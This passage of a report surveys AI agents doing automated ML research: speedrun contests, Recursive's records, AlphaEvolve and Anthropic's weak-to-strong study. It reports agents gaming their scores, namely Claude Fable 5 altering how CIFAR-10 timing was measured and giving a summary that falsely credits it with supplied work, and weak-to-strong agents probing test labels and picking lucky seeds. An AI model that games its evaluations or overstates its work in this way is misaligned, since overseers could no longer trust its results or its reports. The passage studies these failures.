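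Another experiment is closer to recursive self-improvement because each attempt built on the agent's own earlier code. With every hint available, o3-mini recovered about 60% of the first human speedup, about 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started the second task from the human code instead, it recovered about 60% of the second speedup, so its own code was evidently a worse starting point.

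These models are now far behind the best models, but the benchmark shows how well agents performed in mid-2025. Some of the records were probably in the models' training data, which should have made the tasks easier.

### New records and their price

By early 2026, agents were contributing to the contest itself. Its official history credits four records to AI systems, each alongside a human contributor. One of the systems, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months without the human contestants noticing. METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate in depth, but most of the recent human records were similar. The history does not show how much the people guided the agents, how many attempts failed or what the attempts cost.

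To compare costs, METR started six models from record 78, which had a time of 85.56 seconds. Each model could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of 32 graphics processors. To measure human effort, METR's researchers interviewed two frequent contributors and had a language model estimate the work behind each record. They concluded that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour.

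GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR ran the code again. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real improvement of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Getting the same improvements from people would have cost an estimated $3,750 and $2,500, respectively. Opus 4.8 was better value than a person only on budgets up to $3,300, and GPT-5.5 only up to $2,300.

These limits depend heavily on the human price, which is very uncertain. If a 1% improvement costs $1,000 of human labour, the limit for Opus 4.8 falls to $120; if it costs $10,000, the limit rises to $14,400. The agents also spent 70–90% of their money on experiments, many of them probably unnecessary, so a better harness could have achieved the same gains for less money.

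The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes made by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and would have accepted about 70% of their ideas, though he or she described the work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The maintainer's favourite was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying how long each training step took. The maintainer rejected an idea to stop updating part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. This saves time in the contest, but it is tuned so closely to the target that it would be fragile anywhere else.

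### 153 runs without the internet

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, describes a much larger experiment. The company, which trains AI models and builds tools for training them, made 153 runs with 18 models. Each run had eight H200 graphics processors, and the longest lasted more than eight days.

The agents competed in a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. The model, the data and the target loss of 3.28 are fixed. Contestants may change the optimizer (the rule that turns the model's errors into updates to its weights), the starting weights, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. The best human result, a submission still awaiting acceptance, was 2,600 steps.

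Each agent received the code, a rulebook and an instruction to keep lowering the number of training steps without asking for help. It could reach its own language model but nothing else on the internet. To claim a record, it had to train its recipe eight times from fixed random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in a training run. Its average loss across those runs had to be below 3.27859, slightly stricter than the contest's target of 3.28. A recipe whose true average was exactly 3.28 would pass about once in a thousand claims, so an agent that made 20 such claims would have about a 2% chance of a false record.

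Claude Fable 5 did best, with 2,726 steps. Its share of the gap between the starting recipe and the human record was

(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 / 690 = 81.7%

The table gives selected results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result (steps) | Share of gap closed | Length of run (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
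| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 26.8% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

No agent beat the human record. Fable 5's 81.7% may overstate how close it came, because the last steps are probably the hardest to remove.

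The ranking is less certain than the final column of steps suggests. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising after a day, so the runs differ greatly in length. Fable 5 ran for three times as long as Opus 5. After 24 hours, Fable 5 led by only 35 steps, less than the typical difference of about 54 between two runs of the same model. The broad tiers are more reliable, because Fable 5 and Opus 5 led whether the company compared models at equal time, equal numbers of experiments or equal amounts of generated text.

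### Similar ideas, different care

Almost all the models found the same useful ideas, and all the winning techniques resembled published methods. These techniques included limiting the size of weights and updates, keeping learning rates high for longer, and averaging the weights near the end of training. Prime Intellect attributes the difference in results mainly to how the models ran and interpreted experiments.

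Weaker models often rejected an idea after one unlucky run, or because their own code had crashed. Grok 4.5 twice discarded row normalization, a useful technique, because its own implementation had scaling errors. Stronger models repeated borderline tests on three seeds and used all eight only when the result looked promising.

The agents also revisited earlier results. An idea that does nothing in one recipe may help in another, and a component that once helped may become useless. Opus 5 set a new best by retesting a setting after other parts of its recipe had changed. Kimi K3 removed two components from its own earlier record that a new normalization had made unnecessary. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. One late retest saved it 31 steps.

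Kimi K3 also showed why an elegant idea still needs a test. Muon, the contest's standard optimizer, takes the matrix of proposed changes to a layer's weights and evens out its singular values, which describe how strongly the matrix acts in different directions. It does this approximately by repeating the formula

σ → aσ + bσ³ + cσ⁵

where σ is a singular value and a, b and c are fixed numbers. With one common choice of these numbers, six repetitions brought the singular values to between 0.68 and 1.13. Kimi K3 searched for a better choice and brought them all to within 0.1% of 1 in a high-precision calculation. But the trained model's loss rose from 3.28684 to 3.28895, so the agent rejected the change.

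Kimi K3 also tried an optimizer called SOAP and got a loss of 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for Muon. It then tested its version of SOAP on a small artificial problem with a known answer and found that the optimizer was moving almost at right angles to the direction that would reduce the error. Fixing the bug lowered the loss to 3.57, but that was still much worse than Muon, so Kimi K3 dropped SOAP.

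The rulebook overstated the random variation between training runs. In 62 of about 100 agent runs, the agents measured the variation themselves, and these runs clustered near the top of the ranking. In 42 runs, they also found that repeating a recipe with the same seed gives a slightly different loss, because graphics processors do not always calculate in the same order. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that knows this can compare two recipes on one seed and detect a smaller improvement for the same money.

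The evidence that careful testing helps agents succeed is strong but indirect. Prime Intellect read the agents' records and found that the successful agents tested more carefully. But those agents also ran on stronger models, which may have chosen better experiments for other reasons. Researchers could test this directly by giving a weak model a strong model's testing routine and measuring how much of the performance gap it closes.

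### What access to human work adds

Three months earlier, agents had briefly held the record in the same contest. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a two-week attempt by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which could read other contestants' submissions. They made about 10,000 training runs and used 14,000 H200 hours. Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 reached 2,950, both beating the human record of 2,990.

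The agents did this largely by combining and tuning human ideas. Both final recipes used Contra-Muon, a method Opus 4.7 found in another contestant's submission after people had restarted the agent. When the human record moved ahead of the agents, the company gave them another session to catch up. In one phase, the company required every idea to pass a novelty test, and neither agent improved on the baseline. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on the work but sometimes to restart an agent, change its direction or enforce the rules.

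GPT-5.5 reached only 3,234 steps in the August experiment. That run lasted about a day, so the lack of internet access does not explain the whole difference. Still, the two results suggest that human submissions helped the May agents a great deal. Prime Intellect concluded that those agents needed new human records to keep improving.

Fable 5's result makes that conclusion less secure for newer models. Without internet access and under a stricter test, it got well below 2,990 steps, the human record in May. This shows that a model can put together a competitive recipe without reading its rivals' latest work, but not that it invented the methods it used, since some published ones may have been in its training data.

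Agents have done much worse on the version measured in seconds. Prime Intellect cites NanoGPT-Bench, from the company Intology, in which agents without internet access had about 2.7 days on eight H100 processors. They recovered less than 10% of the progress humans had made in five months.

### A new record for CIFAR-10

Fulcrum, a research group developing a benchmark for AI research, had agents compete in a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. The network must reach 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, using a single A100 graphics processor. The record was 1.978 seconds.

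Fulcrum tested Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, running each model five times with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. The agents could run commands and write Python programs but had no internet access. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve the record code, so Fulcrum let them start again from the previous record, which took 2.59 seconds. Most of their gains then came from shortening the training schedule, which Fulcrum had deliberately made slightly too long because the original sometimes missed 94% by chance. In earlier tests, those misses had led agents to waste time fixing code that was not broken.

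Fable 5 cut the record by 7.6%, from 1.978 to 1.828 seconds. Its main idea was progressive resizing, which trains on small images first and larger ones later. Training began with 24-by-24-pixel images, moved to 28 by 28 after several passes through the data, and finished at the full 32 by 32. A 24-by-24 image has only 56% as many pixels as a full-size one, so the early steps take much less computation. The network needs slightly more training because small images carry less information, but the net effect is still faster training.

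Progressive resizing was a standard technique in contests on ImageNet, a larger image collection, but no public CIFAR-10 record had used it, so Fable 5 borrowed the idea from there. Four of its five runs used some form of it, so a lucky accident is unlikely. In one run, Opus 4.8 listed the technique as a possibility, but it wrongly stated that the fastest existing programs already used it and never tried it.

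Fable 5 may have beaten a record that another AI system helped to set, rather than a purely human one. The 1.978-second program came from Hiverge, a company whose AI system is also one of the four that METR found in the NanoGPT history. Fulcrum found that Fable 5 had memorised the whole Hiverge program during training. This gave it no unfair advantage here, because it started from that program anyway, but an agent given a weaker start could easily appear to rediscover a record it had memorised.

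### How most of the measured gain disappeared

Fulcrum's test software initially showed an average improvement of 22.0% for Fable 5. After Fulcrum's researchers removed the gaming from Fable 5's best program and ran it 200 times, the improvement fell to 7.6%. Gaming accounted for most of the original gain, but its exact share is unclear because the two figures come from somewhat different timing methods.

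Fable 5's simplest trick was to prepare all the altered training images before timing began, whereas the record program did this during the timed period. If Fulcrum had accepted that, the agent's best time would have been 1.766 seconds. Fable 5 also submitted copies of the same program repeatedly, hoping to get a faster machine. This could lower the time to 1.726 seconds without improving the program. In its best run, it also added a 60-second pause before the timer started so the processor could cool down and run slightly faster.

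All three models tried to change what the test measured, but Fable 5 did it more often and more cleverly. It often began these attempts after finishing its legitimate work. In one run, it reported that the work was complete after using half its tokens. An automatic message prompted it to keep improving the score, and it started looking for ways to cool the processor.

In Fable 5's logs, the word "genuine" usually described only changes to the training method or the code that ran it. The model could apparently distinguish these from the search for a fast machine, even as it pursued both. Its reports were still unreliable. In one run that made no real improvement, the final summary wrongly credited the model with several features of the program that Fulcrum had supplied.

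Prime Intellect found no cheating in hundreds of hourly audits. The design of its contest probably helped. A faster processor cannot reduce the number of training steps, and the agents could not change the seeds or the program that checked their claims. In earlier runs with looser rules, agents had abused the statistical test by varying the number of samples.

### Three records from one system

Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports new best results on three benchmarks. Recursive is a company that aims to build self-improving AI. Its system proposes an idea, writes the code, runs an experiment and uses the result to choose the next one. It explores many lines of research at once and combines those that work.

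| Benchmark | What it measures | Previous best | Recursive's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat | Prediction error after five minutes of training, in bits per byte | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Seconds to reach a loss of 3.28 | 79.7 | 77.5 |
| SOL-ExecBench | Average speed score on 235 graphics-processor programs, where 1.0 is the estimated hardware limit | 0.699 | 0.754 |

The NanoChat task comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who released a small program for agents to improve overnight. Several dozen people and hundreds of their agents then worked on it together in a project called autoresearch@home. Recursive's system beat their best result by 0.0263 bits per byte, or about 2.8%. The project's best program also needed about 1.3 times as much training time as Recursive's to match Karpathy's original overnight result.

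The system achieved this gain by combining changes to the network's architecture, attention mechanism, optimizer, training objectives and compiler settings. One of the largest improvements came from a richer memory for the most recent tokens.

In a second test, the system started from a deliberately basic network and lowered the error from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than autoresearch@home's best result. Recursive acknowledges that the underlying language models may already have learned many of the techniques, so this does not prove that the system discovered them independently. Making the techniques work together, which the agents of 2025 had failed to do, may have been harder.

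The NanoGPT gain was 2.2 seconds, or 2.8%. From METR's figures, the average record since early 2025 had cut the time by about 1.3%, so this gain equalled about two average records, or some $7,000 of human labour at the estimated price. Amazon, announcing a partnership with Recursive in July 2026, described the achievement as beating "a two-year human leaderboard record". The contest was two years old, but the 79.7-second record was at most about three months old, because the best time in March had been 85.56 seconds. AI agents had also already contributed to the contest.

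Recursive's system beat the previous best score on SOL-ExecBench by 0.055. The previous best was 0.301 below the estimated hardware limit, so the system closed about 18% of the gap. This is a substantial average gain across 235 programs, though some of them may not have become faster.

Recursive chose benchmarks with clear scores that are hard to exploit, and it checked its results for gaming and random variation before counting them as progress. On NanoChat, it also removed minor gaming from the older, competing program, which would otherwise have kept an advantage that the new program was not allowed. It then tested the older program with ten random seeds.

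The NanoGPT result was soon beaten. By late October 2026, the record was 39.9 seconds, about half of Recursive's time. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) then cut it to 6.7 seconds by giving the model hints looked up from n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens. This single change cut the time by a factor of 6.0, more than all the earlier records since the start of 2025 combined, which had cut it by a factor of about 5.4, from 214.2 to 39.9 seconds.

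That step was far larger than the 1–3% improvements that METR's agents and Recursive's system had found earlier in code that people had already optimized heavily. Their small gains therefore did not mean that little was left to find. The agents had searched mainly near the existing recipe, where each experiment takes few resources and a small gain is likely.

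## How can rediscovery be told apart from a real gain in capability?

A faster training recipe or a higher test score shows an improvement, but not its source. The agent may have remembered a published solution, tried enough small variations to find a better one, made fuller use of what its base model could already do, or had an idea that nobody had used before. A single gain can come from several of these sources, and each has its own test.

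| Source of the gain | Test that would expose it |
|---|---|
| Recall of a known solution | Ask the model what it knows about the task, and start it from work published after its training data ends |
| Search over small variations | Give a random or automatic search the same budget |
| Elicitation of ability the base model already had | Run the unmodified agent many times on the same tasks |
| An idea not used before | Search earlier work for the idea, then remove one component at a time to see what the gain depends on |

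The source of a gain matters for recursive self-improvement because some sources run out. An agent that only recalls published solutions stops improving once it has used them all, and elicitation cannot take an agent past the limits of its base model.

### Recall

METR first started its agents from record 12 of the NanoGPT speedrun, which dates from November 2024. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ended in January 2026, wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and began with value embeddings, the change behind record 14. When METR asked about recent records, both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 named several set after record 12. METR left these runs out of its main results.

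GPT-5.5 was harder to judge. Its output never mentioned remembering anything, but some of its changes closely resembled records 18, 22 and 24. It may have derived them independently or reproduced them without saying so. A memory probe may not settle the question either. A correct answer proves that the model has learned the solution, but the solution may have influenced its changes even if it answers wrongly.

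Starting from a record set after a model's training cutoff gives better protection against rediscovery. METR restarted its agents from record 78, set in March 2026, after the training cutoff of every model except Opus 4.8. It then asked the models about later records, and none, including Opus 4.8, showed knowledge of any. The 1–1.5% gains in those runs are therefore unlikely to come from remembered records.

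Improvements to recent code could still rest on remembered research. A model that has never seen the next record may have read the paper behind it, and METR acknowledges that this indirect recall is harder to rule out. Starting from recent code also has a drawback, because other agents may already have made the improvements that agents find most easily. When a model has memorised the record itself, as Claude Fable 5 had in the CIFAR-10 contest, experimenters can start it from that record and count only what it adds.

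### Search over small variations

In METR's experiment, GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its solution. Most were different combinations of a few settings, such as how long to continue training after the planned schedule and how quickly to average the weights. A program that picks settings at random could do much the same without understanding any of them.

Researchers can test this by giving a random search program the same budget as the agent and crediting the agent only with the gain beyond what the program finds. The random search should cover all the settings in the starting code, since choosing which ones to vary is part of the agent's skill. METR reports no such comparison, so nobody knows how much of its agents' progress a random search would have matched. Gideoni and colleagues ran a similar test on mathematical problems and found that simple repeated sampling often did as well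 as an elaborate evolutionary system.

One test is whether a search over existing settings could have found the change. In METR's runs, Opus 4.8's most valuable change cut the training schedule from 1,450 steps to 1,390 and gave the last of three stages 38% of the steps instead of a third. METR estimated the gain at 0.6–0.8%, and a search over four numbers could have found it. GPT-5.5 rewrote the code that loads training data, for an estimated gain of 0.4%. No search over existing settings could have produced this, because the new code did not correspond to any setting.

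A large search also produces lucky results. METR guarded against this with at least 40 more runs of every solution that appeared to make progress.

### Elicitation

If an agent solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. If a new harness raises its success rate on a single attempt to 80%, the agent has become much more reliable, but the base model could already solve the task. If the original agent instead fails 300 times in a row, its success rate is probably below 1%, and a harness that raises it to 80% has added a capability the original agent lacked.

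Wang and colleagues ran a version of this test on Terminal-Bench. Given five attempts, the original harness did at least as well as the evolved one, so there was no sign that evolution had extended what the agent could do.

Repeated sampling can mislead when answers are easy to guess, because an agent with no relevant ability will eventually guess right. It also shows only that a gain exceeds what the original agent could do, not what the base model could do. An agent without a tool for opening images will fail an image task however often it tries, and adding the tool may let the model use an ability it already had. The experimenter has to give the original agent the same tools and information before crediting the loop with a new ability.

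Elicitation can still be valuable. A loop that needs ten correct steps in a row will almost never finish if each step succeeds 10% of the time, but will finish about one time in nine if each succeeds 80% of the time.

### New ideas

To credit a gain to a new idea, researchers have to show both that the idea is new and that it caused the gain. A search of earlier work cannot prove that no precedent exists, and whether it finds one depends on who searches. AIDE²'s search policy was new to the engineers at Weco, for example, but its main ideas were familiar to specialists in search algorithms.

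Removing one component at a time shows what the gain depends on. This is necessary because the estimated gains from individual changes can add up to more than the gain from the complete solution. In METR's figures, the estimated gains from GPT-5.5's five main changes add up to 1.6–1.7%, but the complete solution was only about 1% faster when METR ran it again. Opus 4.8's changes add up to about 2%, compared with a confirmed gain of 1.5%. Some of the estimates were probably too high by chance, and some of the changes may have overlapped.

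Removing one component at a time can mislead. If two components do the same job, removing either one leaves performance unchanged, so both look useless. If two components help only in combination, removing either eliminates the whole gain, so each appears responsible for all of it. Testing pairs as well as single components would resolve both cases, but it requires more tests.

### How METR grades speedrun advances

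METR graded all 77 NanoGPT records up to March 2026 on depth (how non-obvious an idea was) and provenance (where it came from).

| Scale | Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Shallow | Tuning a setting or making a simple use of a library | Upgrading the PyTorch software |
| Depth | Moderate | An adaptation that requires expertise | Changing the batch size in three phases |
| Depth | Deep | A novel idea, or an unexpected use of one from another field | Bigram Hash Embedding, which adds information about pairs of tokens to each layer |
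| Depth | Breakthrough | New research that others widely adopt | The Muon optimizer |
| Provenance | Imported | Taken directly from a paper or library | The Flash Attention 3 library |
| Provenance | Adapted | Existing work with significant changes | Skip connections borrowed from the U-net image network |
| Provenance | Invented | The core idea originated in the contest | Paired Head Attention |

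The depth of a change is a poor guide to the size of its gain. Record 12 consisted mostly of switching to the newly released FlexAttention library, yet it brought a 30% speedup. Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times faster, compared with 31 times for all changes combined.

The grades are one researcher's judgements, made with help from Claude Code. The "breakthrough" grade also requires wide adoption, which takes time, so no recent record could have earned it, whether set by a person or an agent.

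The four records credited to AI systems were all shallow or moderate, and METR classed them as imported or adapted. A system called Station set one of them, record 72, by raising the minimum learning rate, which is tuning, and by training on shorter sequences first, which is a version of a known technique.

METR did not grade the changes from its own experiment, but its definitions are fairly easy to apply to them. Opus 4.8's shorter schedule is shallow, because it changes a few numbers. GPT-5.5's data loader is arguably moderate, because the model rewrote several parts of the loading code using known programming methods. Fable 5's progressive resizing in the CIFAR-10 contest would count as imported or adapted.

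The contest's maintainer used a more practical standard, judging whether a change was worth including in the shared code. By that standard, about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's would count. The maintainer also considered the agents' changes "less useful for helping out on other models". That is a separate problem from lack of novelty, since Flash Attention 3 was imported from elsewhere but is useful for many models.

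### AlphaEvolve's tally

Mathematics makes it easier to check whether a result is new, because the best known answer to a problem is often a published number. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that searches for better answers by evolving programs. A person supplies a starting program and a scoring function. Two Gemini 2.0 models propose changes, the function scores each new version's output, and a database keeps a varied set of good versions to build on. For many problems, the evolving program is itself a search method that has a fixed time to improve the best answer so far.

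Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems, starting from simple or random constructions. The system matched the best known result on about 75% of them, beat it on about 20%, and fell short on about 5%. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) later used the system on 67 problems and report that it matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several.

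The matches are hard to interpret because the Gemini models may have seen the known answers during training. On some problems, the known answer may also be the best possible one, so any good search would find it. A memory probe and a plain search could help separate these explanations, but outsiders could not run them at first because Google DeepMind had not published the list of matched problems. The improvements are more informative because answers that nobody had found could not have been in the training data.

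In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, counts 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve improved earlier results: seven in elementary geometry, five in analysis and one in combinatorics. Some of the gains were tiny, such as lowering a bound in a problem posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924. AlphaEvolve also found a way to make 593 equal spheres touch a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record.

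Davis doubts that this last result is as interesting as the human work before it, which studied geometric symmetries and produced records in three dimensions. AlphaEvolve's arrangement improved a single number. He also notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose how much human time, how many attempts or how much computation the results took, though Google DeepMind (2025) did say that most experiments took only hours to set up. Without the other figures, nobody can compare AlphaEvolve with a simpler search given the same resources.

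### Was the matrix result new?

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Novikov and colleagues call it the first improvement on Strassen in this setting in 56 years.

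Other methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed. cp4space (2022), a mathematics blog, had described a little-known method by Shmuel Winograd that also takes 48. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on a forum for users of the Maple mathematics software, reports that Abraham Waksman's 1970 method needs only 46 if division by 2 is possible. Google DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor had also found a method with 47, but only for arithmetic with the two numbers 0 and 1.

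Winograd's and Waksman's methods do not refute the claim, because they assume that the entries commute, meaning that a × b = b × a. To multiply large matrices quickly, a program divides them into blocks and uses the 4×4 method on the blocks, then again on the blocks within those. The blocks are matrices, which generally do not commute, so the older methods fail at this step. AlphaEvolve's method still works, and when applied repeatedly to n×n matrices it needs a number of operations that grows as n^2.792, compared with n^2.807 for Strassen's. Novikov and colleagues mention the older methods in a footnote and make the same distinction.

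*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) raises a more serious challenge. Its footnote on AlphaEvolve's result notes that earlier work had announced a similar one. If the earlier result was equivalent, AlphaEvolve was not the first to reach 48 multiplications, although it may still have found its method independently.

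Davis questioned how useful the method was. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so the method could need anywhere from 50 to 144 for ordinary real matrices. Dumas and colleagues removed this drawback with a change of coordinates that replaces the complex coefficients with fractions and keeps the number of multiplications at 48. People therefore made the result more useful by building on AlphaEvolve's answer.

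A result can be newer than the techniques behind it. AlphaEvolve found the multiplication method by making 15 rounds of changes to an ordinary optimization program. The changes included a standard optimizer called AdamW, random noise to encourage exploration, and a penalty that pushed values towards whole or half numbers. Novikov and colleagues describe several of the ideas as original, but most have close precedents in machine learning. A search of earlier work would find many of the program's parts but not the multiplication method.

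### Can recombination sustain progress?

Sceptics argue that an agent limited to known ideas will eventually exhaust them. In a 2025 online discussion reproduced by frontpage, one commenter argued that the Darwin Gödel Machine only found better ways to organise abilities that language models already had, and expected its progress to level off. Prime Intellect provides stronger evidence, because none of its 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, even though the models seemed to understand optimizers well. The company could not tell whether this was a real limit or a result of the contest. In a few trials, agents seemed slightly less creative when given a tool for searching papers.

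METR illustrates such a limit with an "apple-picking" model. An agent that can find only certain kinds of improvement is like a picker who can reach only the low branches. The picker works quickly at first and then runs out of apples within reach, while a person with a ladder continues. A second run of the agent adds little, because the first has already found the improvements the agent can make. METR's results partly fit this model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 stopped early, but newer models kept finding improvements, at a slowing rate, after spending thousands of dollars.

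Others reply that most human progress also comes from recombining known techniques, and that there are many combinations to try. Fifty techniques can form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and a fifty-first would add 50 more pairs. Most combinations will be useless, but Brunborg cut the time in the NanoGPT contest from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds by giving a modern network hints from n-grams, which researchers had used for decades. On this view, an agent that arrives at a known technique without having seen it has shown the same skill as the person who invented it.

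That last argument is sound, but few experiments meet its condition. Prime Intellect cut off internet access, but its models had probably read about many of the winning techniques during training. METR's runs from record 78 come closer to meeting it, because the models showed no knowledge of later records. To test for independent rediscovery, researchers could compare the agents' changes with the records people set afterwards and count how often an agent found the same idea first.

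The human records allow a direct check on the novelty test. Only one of the first 20 was an invention by METR's definition, and a third of the next 57 were. That makes about 20 inventions in all. METR classed none of the four AI-credited records as an invention, so about 27% of the 73 human records pass, and nearly three-quarters fail. Invented ideas also contributed less to the total speedup:

6.7 (imported) × 3.0 (adapted) × 1.6 (invented) ≈ 32

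This matches the 31-fold speedup, apart from a small rounding error. If every doubling of speed counts equally, inventions account for about 14% of the progress.

Even more of the human records would fail a stricter test. Bigram Hash Embedding counts as invented and deep, although it combines a 2017 hashing method with ideas from the AI company DeepSeek. It would fail if "new" meant that nothing similar exists in the literature, which is closer to the standard Prime Intellect applied to its agents.

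Human inventions don't always begin with an insight either. The contributor behind Paired Head Attention told METR that it came from about three days of trying some 30 ideas, most of which failed. Another record applied a published method, and its gain came from a change in learning rate that the contributor had found by accident.

So a lack of inventions does not by itself show that agents are worse than the human contestants. Since January 2025, about 36% of human records have been inventions. If agents invented at the same rate, four records would include no invention about 17% of the time. In its own experiment, METR judged the gains of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to be worth one or two human contributions each, and none of the models' main changes looks like an invention. If those gains count as two to four more records, the chance of seeing no inventions falls to between 3% and 7%. This suggests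 that agents invent less often, but the sample is small and the grader knew which records came from AI.

The agents' goal may partly explain why they import ideas rather than invent them. METR's language-model judge estimated that a 1% speedup takes about two hours of work with an imported idea and about eight times as long with an invented one. An agent whose goal is the fastest improvement should therefore import whatever it can. The difference may be smaller than estimated, because METR told the judge that inventions probably take longer. The two contributors METR interviewed reported no large difference between ideas from papers and their own.

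Still, the contest could import so many ideas only because researchers elsewhere had invented them. Recombining ideas can sustain progress in one contest for years while new ones arrive from outside. An automated loop that replaced the whole field would have to produce new ideas itself. Fable 5's long run without the internet closed most but not all of the gap to the human record, which is an early indication of how far an agent can go without new human work.

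## Which kinds of expert research work have AI systems exceeded, and which not?

In the speedruns and AlphaEvolve's problems, the agent had a goal and an automatic score. Research also includes work that has neither, such as deciding what evidence would answer a question or noticing that an approach has failed. Compared with experts, AI systems have done best where people had specified most of the problem in advance, and worst where people supplied only a question. Mathematics is the big exception, because people supply only the statement to prove, yet AI systems have solved problems that experts had failed to solve for decades.

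### Making a given program faster

Anthropic gives each Claude model it releases some code that trains a small neural network, and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

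Speedups multiply, so comparing them in doublings is fairer. A 4x speedup is two doublings, while Mythos Preview's 52x speedup is about 5.7, nearly three times as many. Anthropic does not say what speedup the researcher would reach in a week, or what the model's attempts cost.

The 52x result also depends on how slow the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speedup of real training. In the NanoGPT speedrun, where people had already optimized the code for almost two years, Claude Opus 4.8 gained only about 1.5%. The 52x test is good evidence of progress between models, because they all did the same task. It also shows that a model can beat several hours of skilled work on code with plenty of room for improvement, but it is weak evidence about code that specialists have already tuned.

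### An open problem with a fixed score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Anthropic's agents more freedom. The agents worked on how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one, a stand-in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A student model with 4 billion parameters had to learn which of two chat replies was better, using labels from a teacher model with 0.5 billion parameters. Some of those labels were wrong.

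The score was the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher scored 60% and the student would score 80% after training on correct labels, a method that brought the student to 70% would have a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a forum. Their 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. One of their methods, which reached 0.75, checked how well each label fitted the student model's internal representation of similar examples, and trained only on the half that fitted best.

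The agents clearly beat the researchers' result, but the contest was uneven. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could select methods by their scores on the test itself. Some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to learn the correct label. Others trained with many random seeds and built on the luckiest. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks and do not estimate how much they contributed to the 0.97.

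People had chosen the problem, built the datasets and written the scoring. They also gave each agent a different broad direction to explore. Without these directions, the agents converged on a few approaches, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. However, giving the agents a detailed workflow made them perform worse.

Wen and colleagues suggest that research may depend less on "taste", the ability to pick promising ideas, than on trying a wide variety of them. That is plausible for this problem, where each training run took less than two hours. When one experiment occupies a large cluster for weeks, researchers can try far fewer ideas, so picking well matters more.

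The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding datasets after some retuning. Another worked on mathematics but failed on code. Wen and colleagues then tried a third method, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. They suspect they extracted too weak a signal from the larger model, so a better implementation might still work. They report no production test of the method that scored 0.97. So far, the agents have beaten experts at raising a score on small models but have not produced a method that improves Anthropic's own models.

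### Choosing the next step

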